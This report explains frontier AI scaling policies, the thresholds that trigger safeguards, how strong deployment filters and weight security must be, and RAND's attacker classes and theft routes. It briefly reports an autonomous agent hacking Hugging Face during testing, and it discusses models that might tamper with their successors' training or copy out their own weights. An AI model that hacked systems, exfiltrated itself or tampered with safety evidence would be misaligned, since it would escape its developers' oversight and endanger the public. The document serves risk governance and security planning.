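# Security and deployment safeguards for frontier AI models, and how strong scaling policies require them to be

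## Scaling policies and the harms their safeguards are meant to prevent

A scaling policy is a developer's published set of rules that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities. Some companies call theirs a frontier safety framework, "frontier" models being the most capable of the day. A model that can explain a chemistry textbook needs little protection, but a developer should have strong protection ready before its model could guide an amateur to a working chemical weapon. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, which makes the Claude models, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk below an acceptable level. Anthropic has since loosened that promise. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, uses "catastrophic" for the most severe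 harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic deals with lesser harms through other rules.

### Evaluate, compare, safeguard, decide

The developer begins by testing what the model can do. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, staff assess a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. They try to give the model suitable software tools and extra computing time during the tests, because an attacker may do the same and the model could look safer than it is if tested without them. Later versions get a lighter check, and a full reassessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a suite of automated tests that can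 keep up with the company's now frequent model improvements, some of which involve no major training run, alongside slower examinations by experts.

Next the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. Most thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, and a test score alone doesn't show whether a model has reached one. Developers therefore leave a margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it can cross a capability threshold in the time between two assessments. In October 2024 Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest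 threshold for hacking ability. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that threshold.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can take a lot of judgment, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) had earlier judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet a previous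 version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, examined Anthropic's August risk report with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared that filing with Anthropic's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, which concluded that this model had not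 met the threshold. Zinner is right that both can be true, since one statement concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, the threshold is a poor trigger because well-informed people can disagree about whether the same models have crossed it.

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer has to put matching safeguards in place. Weight security is meant to stop outsiders, insiders and the model itself from copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent serious harm through a model that people are allowed to use. Anthropic used to list the controls for future models under numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It found fixed lists too rigid and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, though it still uses the name ASL-3 for some current protections.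 Google likewise may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the threshold. How strong the safeguards must be depends on the capability and on the attacker the developer has in mind.

In the last step, the developer ordinarily decides for itself whether to proceed, based on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". For a model that has reached one of its critical thresholds, Google also calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

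A developer can also delay a model well before release. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to strengthen the security of its model weights and the model's alignment with human values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training.

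### Why a stolen copy escapes the safeguards

Much of this protection works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. When a customer uses ChatGPT or Claude, the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay on the provider's servers. The customer only sends questions and receives answers. The developer can screen both with classifiers, which are models that score text for signs of prohibited use. It can also keep logs and close accounts. When someone finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, the developer can patch the weakness for every user at once.

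A thief who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's classifiers and without an account that could be closed. The copy keeps the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, because training built that habit into the weights, but the thief can change the weights by training the model further. Google gives this as its reason for guarding them, noting that release or unauthorized modification may allow someone to remove safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model." The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy the way it can withdraw a product.

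Theft may not be the largest danger for every capability. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must stop. It argued that the weapons threat at that level involves large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, one that works across the board, would make this possible more readily than theft. Google similarly reasons that the poorly resourced groups that would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be the most capable thieves. Theft is a greater worry for models that speed up AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to build a more capable model, and so gain every other dangerous ability too.

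### Three routes to catastrophe

Scaling policies try to prevent catastrophe from three sources: theft of the model's weights, misuse by someone with access to the model, and harmful action by the model itself.

Weight security is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. It includes limiting which employees can access them, requiring a second person to approve any access, and constantly monitoring for copying.

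A person can try to misuse a model without breaking into any systems, by using an ordinary customer account to ask for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, perhaps disguised as something harmless. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent this. Google's list includes training the model to refuse, monitoring, detecting and patching jailbreaks, acting against abusive accounts and verifying who users are. Employees have access too, often to versions with fewer restrictions. Google considers background checks and access limits enough against insiders for its present misuse thresholds. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strict enough to bind a company's own chief executive.

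A model may cause harm that nobody intended. It may pursue an assigned goal by means that no one authorized, or it may have picked up dangerous goals in training. Anthropic's policy singles out AI systems that do much of the work inside AI companies, since these could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Part of this has already happened in a milder form. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, as CNA noted in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The safeguards against such action are containment, monitoring and alignment training, and they have to start before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close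 monitoring once its own staff use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once the public uses it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, distinguishes misuse from loss of control by what each depends on. Whether people can misuse a model depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether the developer loses control depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can inspect its internals, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold the model back when something looks wrong. This distinction is useful because a classifier that screens customers' questions does nothing about an agent that misbehaves in a training run. The categories overlap in one case, since a model that copied itself out of the developer's systems would be stealing its own weights. Google counts protection against this among the purposes of weight security.

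### The three main policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, which makes their policies easiest to compare there.

The latest version of Anthropic's policy appears to be 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. Its threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers, vetted access for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others continued,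 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

OpenAI's policy is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Models that reach the High threshold in any of these need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. According to the wording METR reproduces in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company still referred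 to the April 2025 text when it placed Astra at Critical in September, and it does not appear to have published a successor by December. A separate document from May 2026 explains how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European law, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The latest version of Google's policy appears to be 3.1, published on April 17, 2026. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). One of them, "CBRN uplift level 1," covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches this level if it makes actors with low to medium resources so much more likely to cause harm that it adds expected harm "at severe scale." For this level, Google recommends security for model weights slightly above the second of five grades defined by the research organization RAND. Version 3.1 added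 lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

In these definitions, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as the industry advances, so a model can cross either threshold even if rival products already offer the same help. In that case, its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do, might be small. Google considers marginal risk later, when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, so that decision can change as rival products improve.

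### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of scaling policies in 2023. Anthropic published its policy on September 19 of that year and was the first company to do so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, and California had passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought everyone should do. GovAI preferred candor about constraints to promises that the company would not keep, but worried that other developers would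 use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google published version 3.1 of its policy in April, and OpenAI was rewriting its own by August.

METR's comparison covers the twelve policies as they stood in December 2025, before Anthropic and Google rewrote theirs. All twelve include deployment safeguards, and eleven include weight security, the exception being the policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company. METR found capability thresholds in nine policies and none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. These three companies promise safeguards without stating a level of danger that would call for stronger ones, so their documents are scaling policies only in a loose sense. Nine policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether each element was present, so a general promise of weight security counted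 the same as a detailed list of controls.

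## How the required strength of a safeguard is set

How often a safeguard may fail depends on who might attack, how much the model would help them, how much damage a successful attack would do, and how much risk the developer is willing to accept. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts no numbers on this reasoning, but working through the arithmetic makes its wording, and Anthropic's, easier to judge.

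### From the attacker to the failure rate

In May 2025 Anthropic had one weapons threshold for models that could help people with a basic technical background, and a higher one for models that could help "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams. Many more people belong to the first group, and each is far less likely to succeed alone. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards at the lower threshold because a model that helps this group could greatly increase the number of people able to cause damage with these weapons, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve as much. The attacker's skill also affects how well a safeguard works, since a filter that stops an amateur may not stop a state's hackers.

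Uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm from using the model, matters in absolute rather than relative terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a model that makes an attack ten times as likely may add little risk if the attack was almost impossible before.

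OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its Critical threshold for biology concerns a new biological agent that could kill millions. A developer that wants to hold the risk constant has to accept fewer safeguard failures as the possible death toll rises.

Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk model" for a map of the paths from a model's capabilities to harm. They think companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid too little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because the harm may never happen if malicious people can't get hold of the model or if society improves its defenses.

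### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 100 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack. Without the model, 0.1% of them succeed. With the model and no safeguards, 1% succeed, and each success kills 10,000 people. The harm that the model adds is then:

extra deaths per year = attempts × increase in success rate × deaths per success

That gives 100 × 0.9% × 10,000, or 9,000 extra expected deaths a year, on top of the 1,000 expected anyway. If the developer is willing to accept 90 extra deaths, its safeguards must block 99% of the added harm. If each success killed a million people instead, the safeguards would have to block 99.99%.

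An expected death toll is an average. Ninety expected deaths here means a 0.9% chance each year of one more attack that kills 10,000 people, so in most years the model would add no deaths. The 99% refers to whole attempts at an attack, and a filter that catches 99% of dangerous messages may stop far fewer than 99% of attempts. If each message has an independent chance of being caught, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. A single answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, but a developer can't assume that a filter's score on single messages shows how many attacks the filter would prevent.

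The safeguards on the developer's own servers do nothing once someone has stolen the weights. If the stolen copy reaches the same 100 groups, the full 9,000 extra deaths return. With a 1% chance of this each year, the expected total becomes 99% of 90 plus 1% of 9,000, or about 179, which is about twice what the developer was willing to accept.

A better filter can only partly make up for weak security:

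| Yearly chance that the weights are stolen and spread | Share of misuse the deployment safeguards must block to stay at 90 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | No filter is good enough |

At 2%, theft alone adds 180 expected deaths, so even a perfect filter would leave the developer at twice its limit. Excellent security is likewise of little use if any customer can get the same help by asking for it cleverly. A developer therefore has to set the two requirements together.

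The example may overstate the danger from theft, because its 1% counts only thefts after which the copy spreads, and a government that stole the weights might well keep them to itself. But the example also covers only a single year, and a stolen copy remains a risk in later years. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such theft over ten years is nearly 10%.

Rocket launch regulators have had to divide up a risk limit in a similar way. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US aerospace industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to one limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer with one overall limit could likewise spend its next dollar on security or on filters, whichever reduced the risk more.

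OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report that matches each way the harm could come about with the security controls and other safeguards against it, and estimates the remaining risk. The required safeguards also depend on the type of danger. OpenAI requires only security controls for a model that reaches High capability in AI self-improvement, but a model that reaches High in biology must also have protection against misuse before it is released.

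### How uncertain the inputs are

Nobody knows the true values of the numbers in this example. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many people want to carry out such attacks and how capable those people are. Researchers can at least test uplift by experiment.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of whether language models help novices do biology in a physical laboratory, which they describe as the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and had them work alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,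 and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers. The participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The study mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), against five with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were some signs of a benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and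 estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

The interval is wide mainly because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The similar completion rates are therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

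Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker might use newer models, use them more skillfully, or connect them to specialized tools. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial, though funders had no authority over its design.

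Putting the trial's figures into the invented example shows how much the required safeguard strength depends on the uplift estimate. An uplift of 1.4 times would raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.14% and add 400 expected deaths a year, of which the safeguards would have to prevent 77.5%. At the top of the trial's interval they would have to prevent about 94%, and at the bottom there would be no added deaths to prevent. The example's original tenfold uplift required 99%. Applying a per-task estimate directly to deaths is crude, but even a careful eight-week trial leaves the requirement anywhere from no safeguard to a very good one. The trial also can't rule out that a 2026 model would give skilled users the tenfold uplift.

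### Four ways to state the requirement

Developers can't measure the risk well, so they mostly define the required strength by the attacker a safeguard should stop, the outcome it should achieve, or the controls they will put in place. They could also set a numerical limit on risk, as regulators do in some other industries.

| Strength stated by | Example of the wording | What an outsider could check |
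|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anthropic, May 2025: "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal weights | Whether a hired team with similar skills and money can get in |
| Outcome | OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether the company assessed the remaining risk and gave reasons for accepting it |
| List of controls | OpenAI, April 2025: "strong multi-factor authentication" for access to models | Whether each control is in place |
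| Numerical limit | Koessler and colleagues, as a possible form: the chance that cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage may rise by at most a set number of percentage points | Whether the estimated risk is under the limit, and how the company arrived at the estimate |

Naming the attacker gives a security team something concrete to prepare for. In Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the ASL-2 security standard should thwart most opportunistic attackers, the ASL-3 standard should protect against non-state attackers, and the ASL-4 standard would protect against states. But these descriptions don't specify how often the defense may fail. "Highly protected" could mean a 1% yearly chance of theft, which in the worked example would require a perfect filter, or a 0.1% chance, which would require one that blocks 99.1%. The company also has to define its attackers carefully, as Anthropic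 did when it excluded sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI states its requirement as an outcome and sets out a procedure for deciding whether safeguards meet it. Its staff identify plausible ways severe harm could occur, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and what score it needs. They can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones or different release conditions. OpenAI sets the required scores itself, and its framework gives no figures for them.

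The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the resulting standard "super vague." It argues that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds "necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level," so the phrase can't distinguish the protection a High model needs from the protection a more dangerous one needs. When OpenAI announced the framework, it had claimed the opposite, that it now had stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The criticism seems right to me. The framework lists the kinds of evidence that would count, such as how many resources testers need to break a safeguard and how long the company takes to patch a new jailbreak, but it doesn't specify how many resources or how long. Two companies could therefore adopt the same wording, build safeguards of very different strength, and both claim to comply. For Critical models,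 OpenAI set no standard in the April 2025 text and only promised to halt development until it had specified one.

There are good reasons to leave the choice of safeguards open. A model that only a few vetted laboratories can use needs less filtering than one open to the public, so a single fixed standard would be wrong for one of them. Methods also change quickly. When Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, it suggested Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as possible monitors, and both models are now several generations old. OpenAI also says that many of the techniques it lists still need research. But these reasons don't explain why the pass mark should be open too, since OpenAI could let its engineers choose any method and still publish the score that the method had to reach.

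A list of controls is easy to check but hard to interpret. For models it classifies as High, OpenAI requires security staff on call around the clock, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular audits by third parties. An auditor can confirm all of this without learning how likely a theft is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also argues that nobody can evaluate a level of security from principles like these. Anthropic's 2024 plan was more specific and included planting fake model weights as bait for intruders, but even a detailed list gives no probability to put into the calculation.

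### Numerical limits on risk

A numerical limit on risk could be used directly in the calculation. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits in this way. If a risk falls between them, the company must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

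Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in such limits for AI. A company that sets its limit before testing can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Measuring different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether the company is spending too much on one and too little on another. And because a limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it wouldn't tie companies to methods that soon go out of date.

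The main objection to a strict risk limit is that the risk estimates aren't good enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature, so companies have to rely heavily on models and expert opinion. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, which would be hard to challenge because of the uncertainty. Somebody also has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

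Even the most lenient of those limits is much stricter than the one in the worked example, which allows a 0.9% yearly chance of an extra attack that kills 10,000. To reduce that chance to one in a million, the developer would have to remove all but about 1/900,000 of the added risk, and keep the chance of theft below that level as well. Some of the limits in the survey apply to things like tunnels, so they may not suit a product used worldwide. Still, a tolerance that looks modest when expressed as expected deaths can be very high by the standards of other industries.

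Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk limits mainly to help decide where to set their capability thresholds, and treat them as one consideration among several. That seems sensible given how little the wet-lab trial could settle. OpenAI's definition of severe harm provides half of such a limit, because it gives a severity without a likelihood. Anthropic rates some risks in words, so outsiders can see that an estimate has risen but not by how much. In August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity testing, it raised its estimate of the risk posed by models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low" (Anthropic Transparency Hub, 2026).

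### Acting before the evidence is in

A developer also needs a rule for models that may or may not have reached a threshold. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it made the required case that the model was far enough below it.

The expected-harm calculation supports this kind of caution. Suppose the model in the example has only a one-in-five chance of giving the tenfold uplift, and otherwise gives none. The expected number of extra deaths falls from 9,000 to 1,800, which is still twenty times what the developer was willing to accept. The developer could do without safeguards only if the chance of that uplift were 1% or lower.

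Anthropic applied its rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, virology tests, probing by experts, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. The company couldn't rule out from these results that Opus 4 gave enough help to require ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

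OpenAI's framework has no equally firm rule about the burden of proof. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but staff should start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross it. OpenAI acted early on Astra. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that "preliminary evidence" that the model might be at the Critical level, along with the Hugging Face incident, added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

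Precaution makes a developer's decisions harder for outsiders to follow, because they can no longer infer from the safeguards what the developer believes about the model. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to would-be weapon makers, yet it gave Sonnet 5 the same chemical and biological protections as the more capable Claude Opus 5. To address this, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers define warning levels between the main thresholds and decide beforehand which partial evidence triggers each one. That would leave less room for motivated reasoning after developers see the results.

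### Claude Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, falls into this gap. Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic had reached the same findings for Claude Opus 5 in July. Both models have filters against help with known weapons, but on Opus 5.5 Anthropic also limits access to biology research capabilities that people could use for good or harm. These limits also affect researchers with legitimate projects. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic considers well below Opus 5.5 at the work that novel weapons require, has only the filters. In effect, Anthropic already uses an intermediate level of safeguards, although it has not named the level or published what triggers it.

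How close Opus 5.5 is to CB-2 depends on how one reads the threshold, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a higher bar. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." That might have been enough to cross the threshold under the earlier wording, but Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the new one, while admitting that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models."

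The evidence for such judgments is also hard for outsiders to check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion that the model also fell short of CB-2 depended mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts worked with the model and found its strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance lacking. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, a task in designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Automated tests are easier to repeat, but they may provide little evidence of whether a model can replace a leading specialist over a long project, which Anthropic now has to judge.

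## Protecting model weights from theft: attackers, routes and controls

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways they might steal a model, and describes five corresponding levels of security, which scaling policies still use. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be recovered.

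RAND focused on weights partly because a thief who steals them gets the finished model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to guard than a company's other secrets, since the file is very large and most people who use a model never need to read it.

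### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), uses the same definitions.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
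| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, on routine operations | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

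RAND grouped insiders with syndicates in OC3 because defending against each costs about the same, even though the attackers differ and the defenses only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has access to the company's systems.

The budgets can also make states look weaker than they are, because a state that has already found a flaw in a common web browser can use it on another target for very little, without paying to develop a new attack from scratch. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

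### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a "zero-day," a software flaw the vendor doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a hidden backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
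| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Reconstructing or imitating a model by querying it |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that a computer gives off as it runs |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the developer builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

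Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems, and many need little sophistication. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defense against these routes.

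RAND's experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, assuming an average technology company with basic security. They largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about states, particularly about how easily they can read leaked signals or draw on a stock of zero-days. RAND thinks such assessments probably underestimate the threat. Several national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

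A theft usually combines several routes. An attacker might trick an employee into giving up a password, use it to reach an internal server, and exploit a flaw there to steal the weights. But strong protection against hacking doesn't stop a bribed engineer, so a defender can't make up for a gap on one route by spending more on another.

### Five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
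|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Restricted and logged access, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys for logging in, break-in tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | OC3: syndicates and insiders | Hardened interfaces, caps on how many people have access, approval by several people, an insider-threat program |
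| SL4 | OC4: routine state operations | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with physical access, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also requires two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should still hold after every other layer has failed. Independent layers matter most against states, because defenders have to assume that states know of flaws nobody else has found.

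RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system can "likely" stop, and SL5 by what it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop. It gives no probabilities for these terms, just as Anthropic gives none for "highly protected." If "likely" meant nine times in ten, one serious attempt a year would mean a 10% yearly chance of theft. In the earlier worked example, the filter already had to be perfect when the yearly chance that the weights were stolen and spread was 1%.

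The experts also disagreed about what the upper levels should contain. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It calls its lists benchmarks rather than a compliance standard, so a company that implements every measure on the SL3 list has good evidence, but no guarantee, of SL3 security.

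### Fewer copies, fewer people and shared approval

At SL2, the company may store weights only on servers, not laptops, and it searches its network for stray copies or blocks people from making them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. Most other controls depend on limiting copies, because a thief can ignore a well-guarded server if a researcher has left a copy on a poorly guarded one.

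RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits its output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Limiting access gives attackers fewer people to bribe, blackmail or impersonate, though anyone who still has access could betray the company. Some experts argued that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others argued that such a cut was neither necessary nor feasible.

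At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any copying of the full weights. These rules prevent a single dishonest employee, or a hacker using one stolen account, from completing the theft alone.

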